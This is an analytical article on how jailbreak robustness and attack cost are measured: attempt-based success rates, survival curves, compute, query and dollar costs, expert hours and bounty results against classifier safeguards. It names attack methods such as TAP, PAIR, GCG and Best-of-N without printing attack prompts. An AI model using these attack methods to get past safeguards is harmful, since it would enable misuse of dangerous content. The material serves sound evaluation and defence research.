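Suppose a tester tries ten goals and reaches two on the first attempt. A software crash then ends the runs for three others. Of the five runs that continue, one succeeds on the second attempt. The estimated probability that a goal is still unreached after two attempts is (1 − 2/10) × (1 − 1/5) = 0.64, so the estimate for ASR@2 is 36%. Treating the three crashed runs as failures would give 30%, and dropping them would give 43%.

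The estimator assumes that runs stop for reasons unrelated to their chances of success. This is probably true of crashes, but not when a tester abandons goals that look hopeless. In that case, the curve makes the system look weaker than it is.

Survival curves for jailbreaks often drop steeply and then flatten. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested TAP, an attack in which one model repeatedly rewrites prompts based on the target's answers. On Fable 5, 247 of 477 successes came at the first step of refinement, and the study concludes that spending more computation on later steps brings diminishing returns.

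That may be right, but a spread in difficulty would produce the same pattern even if every attempt were equally good. The easy goals fall first, and the goals that remain are harder on average. Under the Beta model, the expected chance of success on the next attempt after N failures is

α ÷ (α + β + N)

Feng and colleagues used one of the judges to fit an α of 0.37 and a β of 2.14 for the random text changes on GPT-4.1-mini. These values give an expected chance of success of about 15% on the first attempt and 0.4% after 100 failures, even though the attack itself never gets worse. To show that refinement has stopped helping, a study would have to compare later steps with fresh, unrefined attempts at the same remaining goals.

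### Average total attempts

A survival curve is hard to fit into one column of a results table. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) instead reports average total attempts, or ATA. A successful run counts as the number of attempts up to its first success, and a failed run counts as the full limit K:

ATA = (attempts in successful runs + K × number of failed runs) ÷ number of runs

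Alder's ATA is (50 + 900) ÷ 100 = 9.5 attempts, compared with the misleading average of 5 over successes alone.

The study compared ways to order a library of 30 attacks, with a limit of five attempts per request. Its simplest scheduler tried the attacks in order of their past success rates. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it succeeded on 92% of requests on the first attempt and 99% within five, with an ATA of 1.14. On GPT-5.2, it succeeded on 36% on the first attempt and 77% within five. Having a language model order the attacks for each request raised the GPT-5.2 figures to 39% and 79%. The number of attempts to a first success thus depends partly on the attacker, who can lower it by choosing a better order.

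ATA includes the failed runs and needs no assumption about how difficulty varies, so it is a good measure of how many attempts a test used. But it gives only a lower bound on how many attempts success takes. With a limit of K = 5, it counts a goal that would have been achieved on the sixth attempt the same as one that would never have been achieved, and a system that nobody broke would have an ATA of 5. Because ATA can't exceed K, ATAs from tests with different limits aren't comparable.

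### Bounds for individual prompts

*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for predicting how many responses to a prompt it takes for a model to produce an unsafe one. The method gives each prompt a lower bound on that number, with a guarantee on how often the bounds will be wrong. If the tester chooses a 90% level and a prompt's bound is 40, the prediction is that the first unsafe response won't come before the 40th. Over many prompts, such predictions should hold at least 90% of the time.

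The guarantee comes from conformal prediction, a way of correcting a model's predictions by checking them against known outcomes. The tester trains any kind of model to predict the number of attempts from the prompt, then compares its predictions with the results on a separate set of prompts and shifts the bounds until they hold at the chosen frequency. The guarantee holds even if the model predicts poorly, but the bounds will then be too low to be useful.

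Censoring complicates the check, because a run that stopped early may not show whether its bound held. In *Conformalized Survival Analysis* (2021), Candès, Lei and Ren showed how to keep the guarantee when the stopping points are unrelated to the outcomes and the cases are independent draws from the same population. Davidov and colleagues added a way to get more informative bounds from the same limited sampling budget by dividing it among prompts. Shai Feldman and Yaniv Romano address dynamic budget allocation for multi-turn conversations in *How Many Iterations to Jailbreak?* (2026).

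A follow-up, *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026), handles tasks that arrive one after another and instead gives upper bounds on the number of steps an agent should need to finish. In tests on software repair, document retrieval and instruction following, the uncorrected predictor's bounds failed too often. An existing correction set the bounds so high that they were less informative, while the new method's bounds held at close to the target rate of 90%. The paper also proposes using the method for unsafe behaviour, but none of these tests involved jailbreaks.

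Unlike ATA, the conformal approach can separate a prompt that is likely to fail soon from one that should hold for a long time. SABER predicts the rate for a whole population of goals, and it can predict beyond the tester's limit because it assumes a particular shape for the spread. The conformal methods avoid that assumption, but they guarantee 90% coverage only on average over prompts, so the bounds might fail much more often in the most dangerous category. The guarantee also depends on a reliable judge and on new prompts resembling the old ones, and an attacker has good reason to use prompts that don't.

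### Prompt injection over repeated attempts

Developers have begun to publish prompt-injection results for more than one attempt. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has the largest gap in recent figures. VentureBeat took those figures from the model's system card. The figures for the later Claude Mythos Preview come from *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a page of notes on tests that Gray Swan ran with the UK's AI Security Institute. The Astra figure comes from Gray Swan's test described earlier.

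| Model and setting | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.6, restricted coding environment, no safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Mythos Preview, 19 scenarios | 1 | 0.1% |
| Mythos Preview, 19 scenarios | 100 | near zero |
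| GPT-6 Astra, curated injections | 15 | 8.5% |

The scenarios and numbers of attempts differ between rows, so the rows aren't a ranking. The setting matters, though, since the same model's rate was 0% in restricted coding and 78.6% in a graphical interface. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the lowest rate yet on a Gray Swan prompt-injection benchmark, so the Opus 4.6 figures are a poor guide to the company's newer models.

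The Opus 4.6 results also show the effect of unequal difficulty. If every injection had a 17.8% chance on each attempt, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 95% of the time, and at least one of 200 would succeed practically always. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, so some scenarios must be much harder than others. A Beta curve drawn through the two published figures for the model without safeguards would put the rate near 50% at 10 attempts and 74% at 100. Those are rough estimates, because the curve needs both points to define it, which leaves no data to test its fit.

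### Attackers who learn and attackers who are stopped

All the formulas so far treat an attacker as someone who learns nothing from failure. Feng and colleagues say so directly, treating N attempts in sequence as equivalent to N attempts in parallel. That suits an automated attack that resamples blindly, but a person or a model that reads the refusals can improve. The general formula replaces the single p with p_k, the chance that attempt k succeeds after all the earlier ones have failed:

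P(success within N attempts) = 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_N)

If an attacker learns from each failure, so that the chance of success starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point per failed attempt, the attacker has a 43% chance of succeeding within ten attempts. Without learning, the chance would be less than 10%. An extrapolation from attempts that don't build on earlier failures would therefore miss most of the risk from an attacker who learns.

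*Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark of 21 scenarios, gives an attacking model up to 15 rounds in which it can see the target's earlier answers and change its approach. The attacks succeeded 0–1% of the time in the first round and 8.3–19.0% of the time within 15 rounds. Learning from the answers may explain part of the rise, but repetition could explain much of it, because 15 independent attempts with a 1% chance each would succeed at least once 14% of the time. Separating the two effects requires a comparison with 15 rounds in which the attacker can't see the answers. Three attacking models together also found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one found alone, so giving one attacker more attempts does not replace testing with a different one.

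Account bans limit an attacker's chance of ever succeeding. If an attacker has one account, a 1% chance of success per attempt and a 5% risk of losing the account after each failure, the chance of ever succeeding is about 17%, even if the budget allows unlimited attempts. Bans also make the Kaplan–Meier estimate unreliable if the defender tends to catch the attackers who are closest to succeeding, because the runs cut short are then the ones most likely to have succeeded.

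## Attack cost in queries, tokens, computation and money

Attempts are useful for tracking one attack but are a poor unit for comparing attacks, because the work behind each attempt varies. An attempt may be a single short message, or a second model may write and discard a dozen drafts before one reaches the target. Researchers therefore also count queries to the target, tokens, arithmetic operations, time and dollars, and an attack that uses little of one can use a lot of another. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attack on deployed classifiers that took 660,000 queries but cost only about $330, so a query limit could have stopped it even though a spending limit would hardly have slowed it.

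### What each unit captures

| Unit | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the target | How often the attacker contacts the system, and so how many chances the defender has to notice | The length of each query, and all work done elsewhere |
| Tokens | The length of prompts and answers | The size of the model that processes them |
| Floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic steps of computer arithmetic | The work of every model involved, on any hardware | Exposure to the defender |
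| Elapsed time | How long the defender has to react | The total work, since an attacker can run many queries at once |
| Dollars | What the attacker pays for machines and access | Usually, the hours people spend on the attack |

The dollar cost of an attack depends on the provider's token prices as well as the model's safeguards, so dollars are an imperfect common unit for comparing attacks. If a provider halves its prices, its model becomes half as expensive to jailbreak, even though its safeguards have not changed.

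### Finding an attack and using it again

*AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox for testing open models, records queries, elapsed time and FLOPs for each attack. It also separates the resources used to find a working prompt from those used to sample harmful answers with it. GCG uses most of its resources searching for its string of characters, while Best-of-N, which changes prompts at random, uses most of its resources on sampling.

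The split matters because an attacker pays for the search once and for each use separately. If finding the attack costs F, one use costs u and succeeds with probability r, and the attacker wants m harmful answers, then on average

cost per harmful answer = F ÷ m + u ÷ r

Suppose one attack costs $300 to find, and each use then costs $0.05 and succeeds 75% of the time. A second attack needs no search but takes 200 queries per harmful answer, at $0.05 each. The second attack always costs $10 per harmful answer, while the first costs about $300 for a single answer but only $0.37 per answer for a thousand. The first attack is cheaper overall for 31 or more answers.

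The resources used to find an attack are spread only over the requests on which it works. A string that GCG computes for one request may fail on the next, and the attacker then has to search again. A universal jailbreak avoids these repeated searches, so the resources needed to find one are a better indicator of how difficult serious misuse is than those needed to get a single harmful answer.

### Computation as a common unit

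Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, object to query limits because they treat every step of every attack as equally costly. They take their alternative from computer security, where the work factor of a system is the computational effort that an attacker needs to break it. For a model with N parameters that processes L tokens, they estimate

FLOPs ≈ 2 × N × L

A model with 8 billion parameters uses about 4 TFLOPs (trillion floating-point operations) to write 250 tokens. The target model uses roughly this much in one step of JailBroken, an attack that disguises the request in one of eight fixed ways. PAIR also uses computation for an attacking model, which rewrites the prompt after each failure. In each step, GCG evaluates 128 candidate strings on the target and computes a gradient, which takes about 131 × 2 × N × L FLOPs in total, where N is the number of parameters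 and L is the sequence length in tokens. For the same model and 100 tokens, that is 210 TFLOPs, about fifty times as much as the target uses in one JailBroken step.

When an attack may take up to λ steps, R(λ) is the share of runs that succeed, and C(λ) is the average number of FLOPs per run, counting only the steps up to the first success. A risk-compute curve plots R against C as λ grows. Ehghaghi and colleagues summarize it in two numbers:

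compute to 50% risk = C(λ) at the smallest λ for which R(λ) ≥ 50%

average efficiency = area under the curve ÷ largest C

The compute to 50% risk is infinite if the attack never reaches half the goals. The second formula, as written, gives an average risk between 0 and 1, but the published values are in risk per TFLOP, so they must also have been divided by compute.

The experiments covered ten open models and allowed each attack up to ten steps per goal. These are the results on HarmBench for three sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of models from Alibaba:

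| Parameters | GCG: TFLOPs to 50% risk | GCG: ASR | JailBroken: TFLOPs to 50% risk | JailBroken: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 | 99% | 8.2 | 99% |
| 3 billion | 173.7 | 81% | 13.4 | 98% |
| 7 billion | 399.7 | 73% | 22.8 | 94% |

Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that model size protects well against GCG and poorly against templates that need little compute. The success rates support this, but much of the twentyfold rise in the compute GCG needs comes from the larger models' parameter counts. Each GCG step takes compute in proportion to the number of parameters, and the largest model has about 15 times as many as the smallest. An attacker can therefore need far more FLOPs to break a large model without needing many more steps.

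Further training can also undo some protection. Tulu 3, an open model, was hardest to break just after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, when JailBroken needed 52.4 TFLOPs to reach 50% risk. It needed 40.9 after a stage of training on human preferences, and only 25.7 after another on tasks with checkable answers. Safety training of a Qwen3 model slightly raised the compute JailBroken needed, from 21.2 to 24.5 TFLOPs. But it made the model easier to break with GCG, which reached 50% risk on the safety-trained model after 189 TFLOPs and never reached it on the original. In each of these cases, ordinary ASR rises when the attack needs less compute and vice versa, so measuring FLOPs mainly adds a sense of scale and doesn't change the conclusion.

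The absolute figures are less reliable than the direction of the differences. The accounting includes the judge, an 8-billion-parameter model that reads about 2,000 tokens at every step. By the formula, reading them once takes 32 TFLOPs, which is more than the total compute published for JailBroken in any row of the table. Ten steps is also a very short run for GCG, which had 500 in the comparison with Generation Exploitation.

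### A shared query limit

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) makes two objections to measuring attack cost in FLOPs. First, outsiders can't calculate FLOPs for a closed model because its developer doesn't publish the necessary details. Second, two attacks with equal FLOPs can differ greatly in how many queries they send to the target, and the queries are what trigger rate limits and account bans.

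Their protocol limits every attack to B queries per goal and stops at the first success. This gives ASR@B, the share of goals reached within B queries, which is ASR@N counted in queries instead of attempts.

The protocol counts each response the target generates as one query, including refusals, blocked answers, each response in a batch, and warm-up responses. It counts calls to the attacking model separately. It also reports the average number of queries per goal, counting a failed run as B, as average total attempts does for attempts.

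He and colleagues tested 11 attacks on five models, including GPT-4o, with 200 HarmBench goals and a limit of 100 queries. Averages over the five models for four of the attacks show how little complexity bought:

| Attack | How it works | ASR@100 | Average queries per goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | An attacking model rewrites the request, then a template wraps it | 98.7% | 3.9 |
| Best-of-N | Random changes, no attacking model | 81.3% | 42.5 |
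| TAP | An attacking model refines a tree of prompts | 70.3% | 40.3 |
| PAIR | An attacking model refines one prompt | 60.8% | 47.8 |

CodeAttack, a set of eight handwritten templates, reached 90.7% on average and never used more than eight queries on a goal.

The attacks' ranking depended on the query limit, as in the tests by Feng and colleagues. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP led Best-of-N 60.5% to 43.5% after five queries, but Best-of-N led 96.0% to 91.5% after 100.

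ReNeLLM's low query count excludes work on the attacker's side. ReNeLLM checks each rewrite with a filter and may call the attacking model up to ten times before it sends anything to the target. The methods were also tested on GPT-5, with 100 goals from another public list and a limit of 20 queries. ReNeLLM reached 31% of the goals with an average of 26 attacker calls per goal, and TAP reached 50% with 45. Best-of-N made no attacker calls and reached 7%. ReCode, which He and colleagues designed in response to their first results, reached 85% with about seven calls per goal.

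Ehghaghi's objection still partly applies here, because a call to a small attacking model counts the same as a call to a frontier model, and a query of 50 tokens counts the same as one of 50,000. He et al. acknowledge that their counts leave out tokens, prices and the work of writing templates by hand, which makes CodeAttack in particular look better than it should. Their protocol also doesn't yet cover multi-turn conversations. For an outsider attacking a hosted system, though, it is the more useful of the two approaches, because both the attacker and the defender can count queries without knowing how large the model is.

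### A discount for extra queries

Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, put the number of queries into the success rate itself. Each goal receives a score

Z = max(0, S − c × (K ÷ N)²)

S is 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed. K is the number of extra queries after the first, N is the maximum number the test allows, and c sets the size of the penalty. The cost-discounted ASR is the average of Z over all goals. With c = 0.2, the value used in the experiments, a success on the first query scores 1 and a success that uses all N extra queries scores 0.8.

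Their objection to *Risk Under Pressure*, which resembles the one He and colleagues make, is that computation outside the protected system gives the defender nothing to detect, whereas each query is another chance to notice the attack and intervene. The same reasoning counts against using ASR@B alone, because it scores a success on the hundredth query the same as one on the first. He and colleagues partly address this by also reporting the average number of queries.

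Menon and Cheng tested three open models on 100 goals:

| Target | GCG: ASR | GCG: discounted | PAIR: ASR | PAIR: discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 54.0% | 45.3% | 17.0% | 13.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.0% | 39.0% | 31.0% | 24.8% |
| Zephyr 7B | 53.0% | 45.1% | 60.0% | 48.0% |

PAIR's discounted rates are exactly 80% of its ordinary ones because it always ran for its full 20 rounds in these tests, so every success received the largest possible penalty. Its discounted rate therefore adds no information to the ASR. GCG also ran to its limit of 250 steps, but Menon and Cheng counted only the steps up to the one that produced its best string. This difference in counting makes GCG look more efficient than PAIR. GCG also runs on a copy of the model that the attacker controls, where no defender is watching, so the argument for penalizing its steps doesn't apply.

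The score also depends on the limit. Twenty extra queries lower the score for a successful attack by 0.2 when the limit is 20, but by only about 0.001 when it is 250. Menon and Cheng combine two different quantities into one number, so He's complaint about FLOPs also applies to their score. Reporting ASR and the average number of queries separately is more informative and doesn't require choosing a value for c.

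### The AI Security Leaderboard

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, published *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026), which estimates in dollars what an attacker would pay to find a universal jailbreak for each of four leading models. The paper defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

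The team began with 67 techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 can carry a harmful request, and the others disguise it, add context or send a fixed follow-up message. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer assembled another 500. Each set covers the 23 techniques that can carry a request about evenly.

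Trying every combination on all 360 requests would have cost too much, so the tests had three stages. Each combination was first tried on eight requests per domain and advanced in any domain where it succeeded on at least four. It was then tried on 24 new requests in that domain and again had to succeed on at least half. Combinations that passed both stages were tried on all 72 requests in the domain and needed 54 successes to count as universal.

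| Target | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert-guided combinations | Average cost by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

The raw counts understate the value of guidance because the expert set was half the size of the random set. On Grok, about 6% of random combinations and 77% of guided ones were universal. On Gemini, 1.8% and 46% were, a 26-fold difference. The expert mostly exploited weaknesses that random search had also exposed. The two methods' success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten model-domain pairs (two models and five domains). The guided combinations were more likely to work in several domains at once.

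The 75% threshold was probably stricter in practice because the judges undercounted successes. Three automated evaluators all had to agree on a success, and in a check against 600 human labels they missed 23.6% of real successes and accepted 2.3% of failures. After correction for these errors, a measured success rate of 75% corresponds to a true rate of about 98%. Some combinations that worked on 85% or 90% of requests would therefore have fallen below the threshold, so the counts for Grok and Gemini are more likely too low than too high. Nobody can calculate the miss rate for the stronger models, because the human-labelled sample from their predecessors contained no real jailbreaks.

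### How FAR.AI turns a search into a price

The averages of $58 and $278 are the money spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the $58 attack as working in every domain. The technical report supports a weaker claim, since a jailbreak counted if it was universal in at least one domain, and none was universal in biology on Grok 4.5.

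An appendix to the report offers a second estimate, for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak. This attacker takes candidates in random order and tests each on eight requests. A candidate that succeeds on at least half of them goes on to a longer test of 103 requests in total, and the attacker stops at the first that succeeds on 75%. The expected cost is

cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (V ÷ W) × D

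Here c is the average price of a query, s is the average chance that a candidate passes the short test, and V is the number of candidates. W is the sum of each candidate's chance of passing both tests, so V ÷ W is roughly how many candidates the attacker must try. The team discounts unreliable candidates when calculating the chance of passing the long test, counting a measured success rate of 50% or less as zero and only 90% or more as fully reliable. D corrects for candidates that resemble each other.

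In a hypothetical case, a query costs $0.05, one candidate in ten passes the short test, and W is 20 for 1,000 candidates. Each candidate then takes an average of 17.5 queries and costs about $0.88. The attacker tries 50 candidates, which costs about $44. If D is 2, the estimate doubles to about $88.

The overlap between two candidates is the number of techniques they share divided by the number that appear in either, ignoring any that every candidate uses. If w is a candidate's chance of passing both tests, then

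D = sum over all pairs of (w₁ × w₂ × overlap) ÷ sum of w²

Each candidate is also paired with itself, with an overlap of 1. For ten equally good jailbreaks, D is 1 if they have nothing in common, 5.5 if any two different jailbreaks overlap by half, and 10 if all ten are identical. Timm and colleagues reason that ten variations on one idea amount to little more than one jailbreak and are harder to find than ten scattered ones.

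This is doubtful for an attacker who searches in random order. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 candidates work and overlap by half. The formula gives a cost of 100 × 5.5 = 550 candidates. If 100 work, with the same overlap, it gives 10 × 50.5 = 505, only slightly fewer. But the attacker would expect to find the first working candidate after about 91 tries in the first case and 10 in the second, however similar the working candidates are. The plain average is therefore arguably a better estimate of this attacker's cost. D is more informative about the developer's task, because a single fix may block many similar jailbreaks.

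The corrected estimates are higher than the plain averages, and they depend heavily on the short test:

| Domain | Grok 4.5, with short test | Grok 4.5, without | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with short test | Gemini 3.1 Pro, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |

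An attacker who skips the short test and gives every candidate the long one pays roughly five to eleven times as much. When Timm and colleagues varied the other settings, the dollar figures changed but the models stayed in the same order. The order of the domains is less stable. Cyber is Grok's cheapest domain by the plain average, at $24, but the most expensive of the four in the corrected estimates, possibly because of the correction for similar candidates.

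### What the $14,000 bound covers

When a search finds nothing, W is practically zero and the formula would give an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues instead set W to 3, using a statistical rule of thumb. If 3 in 1,000 combinations worked, a random sample of 1,000 would miss all of them only about 5% of the time:

(1 − 0.003)^1000 ≈ 0.05

A sample with no successes therefore gives 95% confidence that fewer than 3 in 1,000 candidates work and that an attacker would need to try more than 333 on average. The published bound is $14,200.

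The $14,200 figure is a bound on an average, so some attackers would spend less. If exactly 3 in 1,000 combinations worked, an attacker would have about a 10% chance of finding one for a tenth of the expected cost. The figure also isn't specific to a model. It is the same for Fable 5 and Sol in all five domains and for Grok and Gemini in biology, with or without the short test. Under the formula, it should vary with each provider's prices and be far lower for an attacker who uses the short test, which suggests that FAR.AI applied one common figure. FAR.AI compares this figure with Grok's plain average of $58 to get its headline spread of more than a hundredfold. With the corrected estimates for Grok, the gap is 69-fold to 139-fold, depending on the domain.

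The 95% confidence applies only to random draws from these combinations. It doesn't cover an attacker who searches differently, because the sample provides no information about how often other kinds of attack succeed. The search method can matter a lot, since choosing the combinations by hand raised the success rate against Gemini 26-fold. Fable 5 and Sol also withstood all 500 guided combinations in the first stage, at a medium reasoning setting that should have made them easier to break. This is good evidence that they resist fixed combinations of known techniques, and FAR.AI treats such resistance as a minimum bar.

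FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the target's answers, although Timm and colleagues say these can be particularly effective against the most robust models. TAP, one such attack, succeeded hundreds of times against Fable 5 in that model's red-team study, though achieving a single goal is much easier than finding a universal jailbreak. The dollar figures also exclude the cost of building FAR.AI's software, so they apply only to an attacker who already has it.

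In November 2026, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* still gave only the July results. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers newer models but reports the chance of a break within one attempt instead of a price. For chemical weapons, that chance was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Converting these rates into dollars would require knowing the price of an attempt and how much goals vary in difficulty.

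## Attack cost in expert hours

FAR.AI's automated search found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol. But according to OpenAI's system card, experts at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found universal jailbreaks in the cyber domain in every round of testing before the GPT-5.6 models launched, often within hours. AISI's testers could see much more of the safeguards than a customer can, and OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks they reported. Still, experts may need only a few hours to jailbreak a system that withstands a cheap automated search, and attack costs measured in tokens don't include those hours.

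### What an expert hour depends on

A figure such as "seven hours to jailbreak" depends on who did the work, what they could see, what counted as success and how the testers measured the time.

AISI times its own expert red-teamers and expects that a novice would need far longer. FAR.AI's expert-guided search showed that changing the attacker can change a result as much as changing the system. OpenAI hires many of the same outside organisations for successive launches, so they start each test with knowledge of OpenAI's policies and safeguards that took many earlier hours to acquire.

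Access reduces the hours an attack takes, as it did in the Astra tests. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI let AISI and four private organisations read the reasoning of its safety monitor and see the classifiers' labels in real time. An equally skilled attacker without that access would probably need more hours.

The success criterion matters because a jailbreak can make the model's answers less accurate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic paper, tested two attacks that split up a request and disguise the answer. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. A tester who counts any forbidden answer as a success will therefore record fewer hours than one who requires an accurate answer.

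AISI has broken every system it has tested, so its published times all come from successful attacks. A bounty programme, which pays outsiders for successful attacks, also attracts people who give up or run out of time. Their runs are censored, and the prize affects how long they keep trying. A participant who leaves after an hour may have run out of ideas or decided that the likely pay wasn't worth a second hour.

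Testers can ask participants how long they worked or estimate the time from usage logs. Self-reports can include reading and planning, but they rely on participants' memory and honesty. Logs are more objective but miss work done away from the system.

### From 10 minutes to seven hours

The best-known result from the AI Security Institute (AISI) is a 40-fold rise in expert time, based on the two biological-misuse jailbreaks described earlier, which took 10 minutes and more than seven hours. AISI counted a jailbreak as successful if the model complied with harmful requests at a high rate, and warns that this doesn't show whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice could use them.

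The 10 minutes exclude the hours someone else had spent inventing the public attack, whereas the seven hours were spent developing a new one. If someone published the new attack, the next attacker might need only minutes to use it, until the developer blocked it. The ratio fairly compares how long an expert needed at the time of each test, but it partly reflects whether any public attack still worked.

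Two search times are also very little data. If each comes from a single search, and the chance of success is the same in every hour, then one success after seven hours is compatible with a true average of about 2 to 280 hours. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two true averages runs from about 1.1 to 1,600. The second system was very probably harder to break, but the 40-fold ratio is only a rough estimate of how much harder.

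Xander Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his AISI team's work, calls attack time a "pretty rough metric" and gives two more comparisons:

| What differs | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Release date: two leading systems, six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |
| Provider: recent models from different companies | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
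| Type of harm: the same model | About 10 minutes for other harms | About 5 hours for biological misuse |

The expert hours needed for an attack differ about 30-fold between harm categories on one model, nearly as much as between the two release dates. Anyone who compared an early model's biological safeguards with a later model's fraud safeguards might therefore conclude that nothing had improved. AISI likewise notes that progress can look rapid or very muted depending on the systems and categories chosen.

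The institute attributes the longer times mainly to companies' investment in safeguards. More capable models aren't necessarily harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, models' scores on a science benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in their robustness. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were quick to break because an attacker can remove their refusal training and switch off any filters.

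### Newer times for cyber misuse

The 2026 figures cover cyber misuse, so they don't extend the biological series. In April, OpenAI reported in its GPT-5.5 system card that AISI needed six hours of expert work to develop a universal jailbreak. The jailbreak drew forbidden content on every malicious cyber query OpenAI supplied, including in long agentic tasks. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but AISI couldn't check the final fix because the version it received had a configuration error.

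The GPT-5.6 jailbreaks, a few months later, were also often found within hours. They appeared to preserve the model's abilities on public tests of offensive cybersecurity, and AISI expected further red teaming to find similar ones. "Often within hours" is too vague to compare with the earlier release's six hours, so there is no good evidence here that the expert time needed for cyber jailbreaks rose or fell between the two releases.

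OpenAI reports a refusal rate of 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra on its own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That suggests an attacker will have to work harder, but we can't convert a refusal rate into hours without knowing how quickly an expert would find the attacks that still work.

### Anthropic's first bounty

Anthropic has published the most detailed records of human effort, starting with a programme described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., January 2025). These classifiers are filters trained on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

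A model graded each answer against a list of the details a useful answer would contain. A jailbreak counted as universal if it got answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's. Nobody found one. When answers had to be about as detailed as the unguarded model's, nobody got more than six. One report seemed to succeed, but it exploited a programming error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the filter flagged an answer.

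Sharma and colleagues estimated the total at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417, using usage logs calibrated against participants' own reports. The paper's headline figure of "over 3,000" comes from the bottom of that range. The rule of thumb behind FAR.AI's bound also applies to hours. If nobody succeeds in 4,720 hours, then with 95% confidence the average effort per universal jailbreak is at least about 1,570 hours for attackers like these participants working on this prototype.

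The prototype also refused too many harmless requests to be practical for ordinary use. A later bounty tested a more practical version that also had an input classifier and an output classifier. Participants found four jailbreaks that got the model to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, after an average of 27 self-reported hours each. The earlier bound therefore did not carry over to the practical version.

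### Vulnerabilities per thousand queries

Cunningham and colleagues used the later bounties to compare four designs. The "last-generation" design uses separate input and output classifiers. The second design uses an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt, and this helps it recognise answers in code. The two-stage design screens all traffic with a classifier that needs little compute and sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger one. The production system replaces that first classifier with a probe that reads the guarded model's internal activity.

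Each campaign received a different amount of effort, so a simple count of successful attacks would favour whichever design people had attacked least. Cunningham and colleagues instead calculate

vulnerability discovery rate = 1,000 × high-risk vulnerabilities ÷ red-teaming queries

A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets a model to answer at least six of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The intervals in the last column, which aren't from the paper, assume that discoveries are Poisson events, meaning they occur independently at a constant average rate.

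| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per thousand | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.010–0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.001–0.032 |
| Two-stage | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.003–0.021 |
| Production | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001–0.028 |

The counts alone don't establish Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion that the exchange classifier is substantially more robust than the last generation, although its measured rate is about half as high. The interval for the exchange classifier contains the interval for the last generation. Overlapping intervals can hide a real difference, but a direct test doesn't establish one either. If the two designs were equally vulnerable, the exchange classifier would have two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about 25% of the time. Anthropic would need about 2.3 million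 queries against each design to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size.

The evidence is somewhat better for the three newer designs as a group. They had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and chance alone would produce a split this favourable to them only about 4% of the time. The true uncertainty is larger because one participant can turn a single idea into several attacks, so discoveries aren't fully independent. There is also a technical reason to expect the exchange classifier to do better, because it can catch coded answers that look innocent without the prompt.

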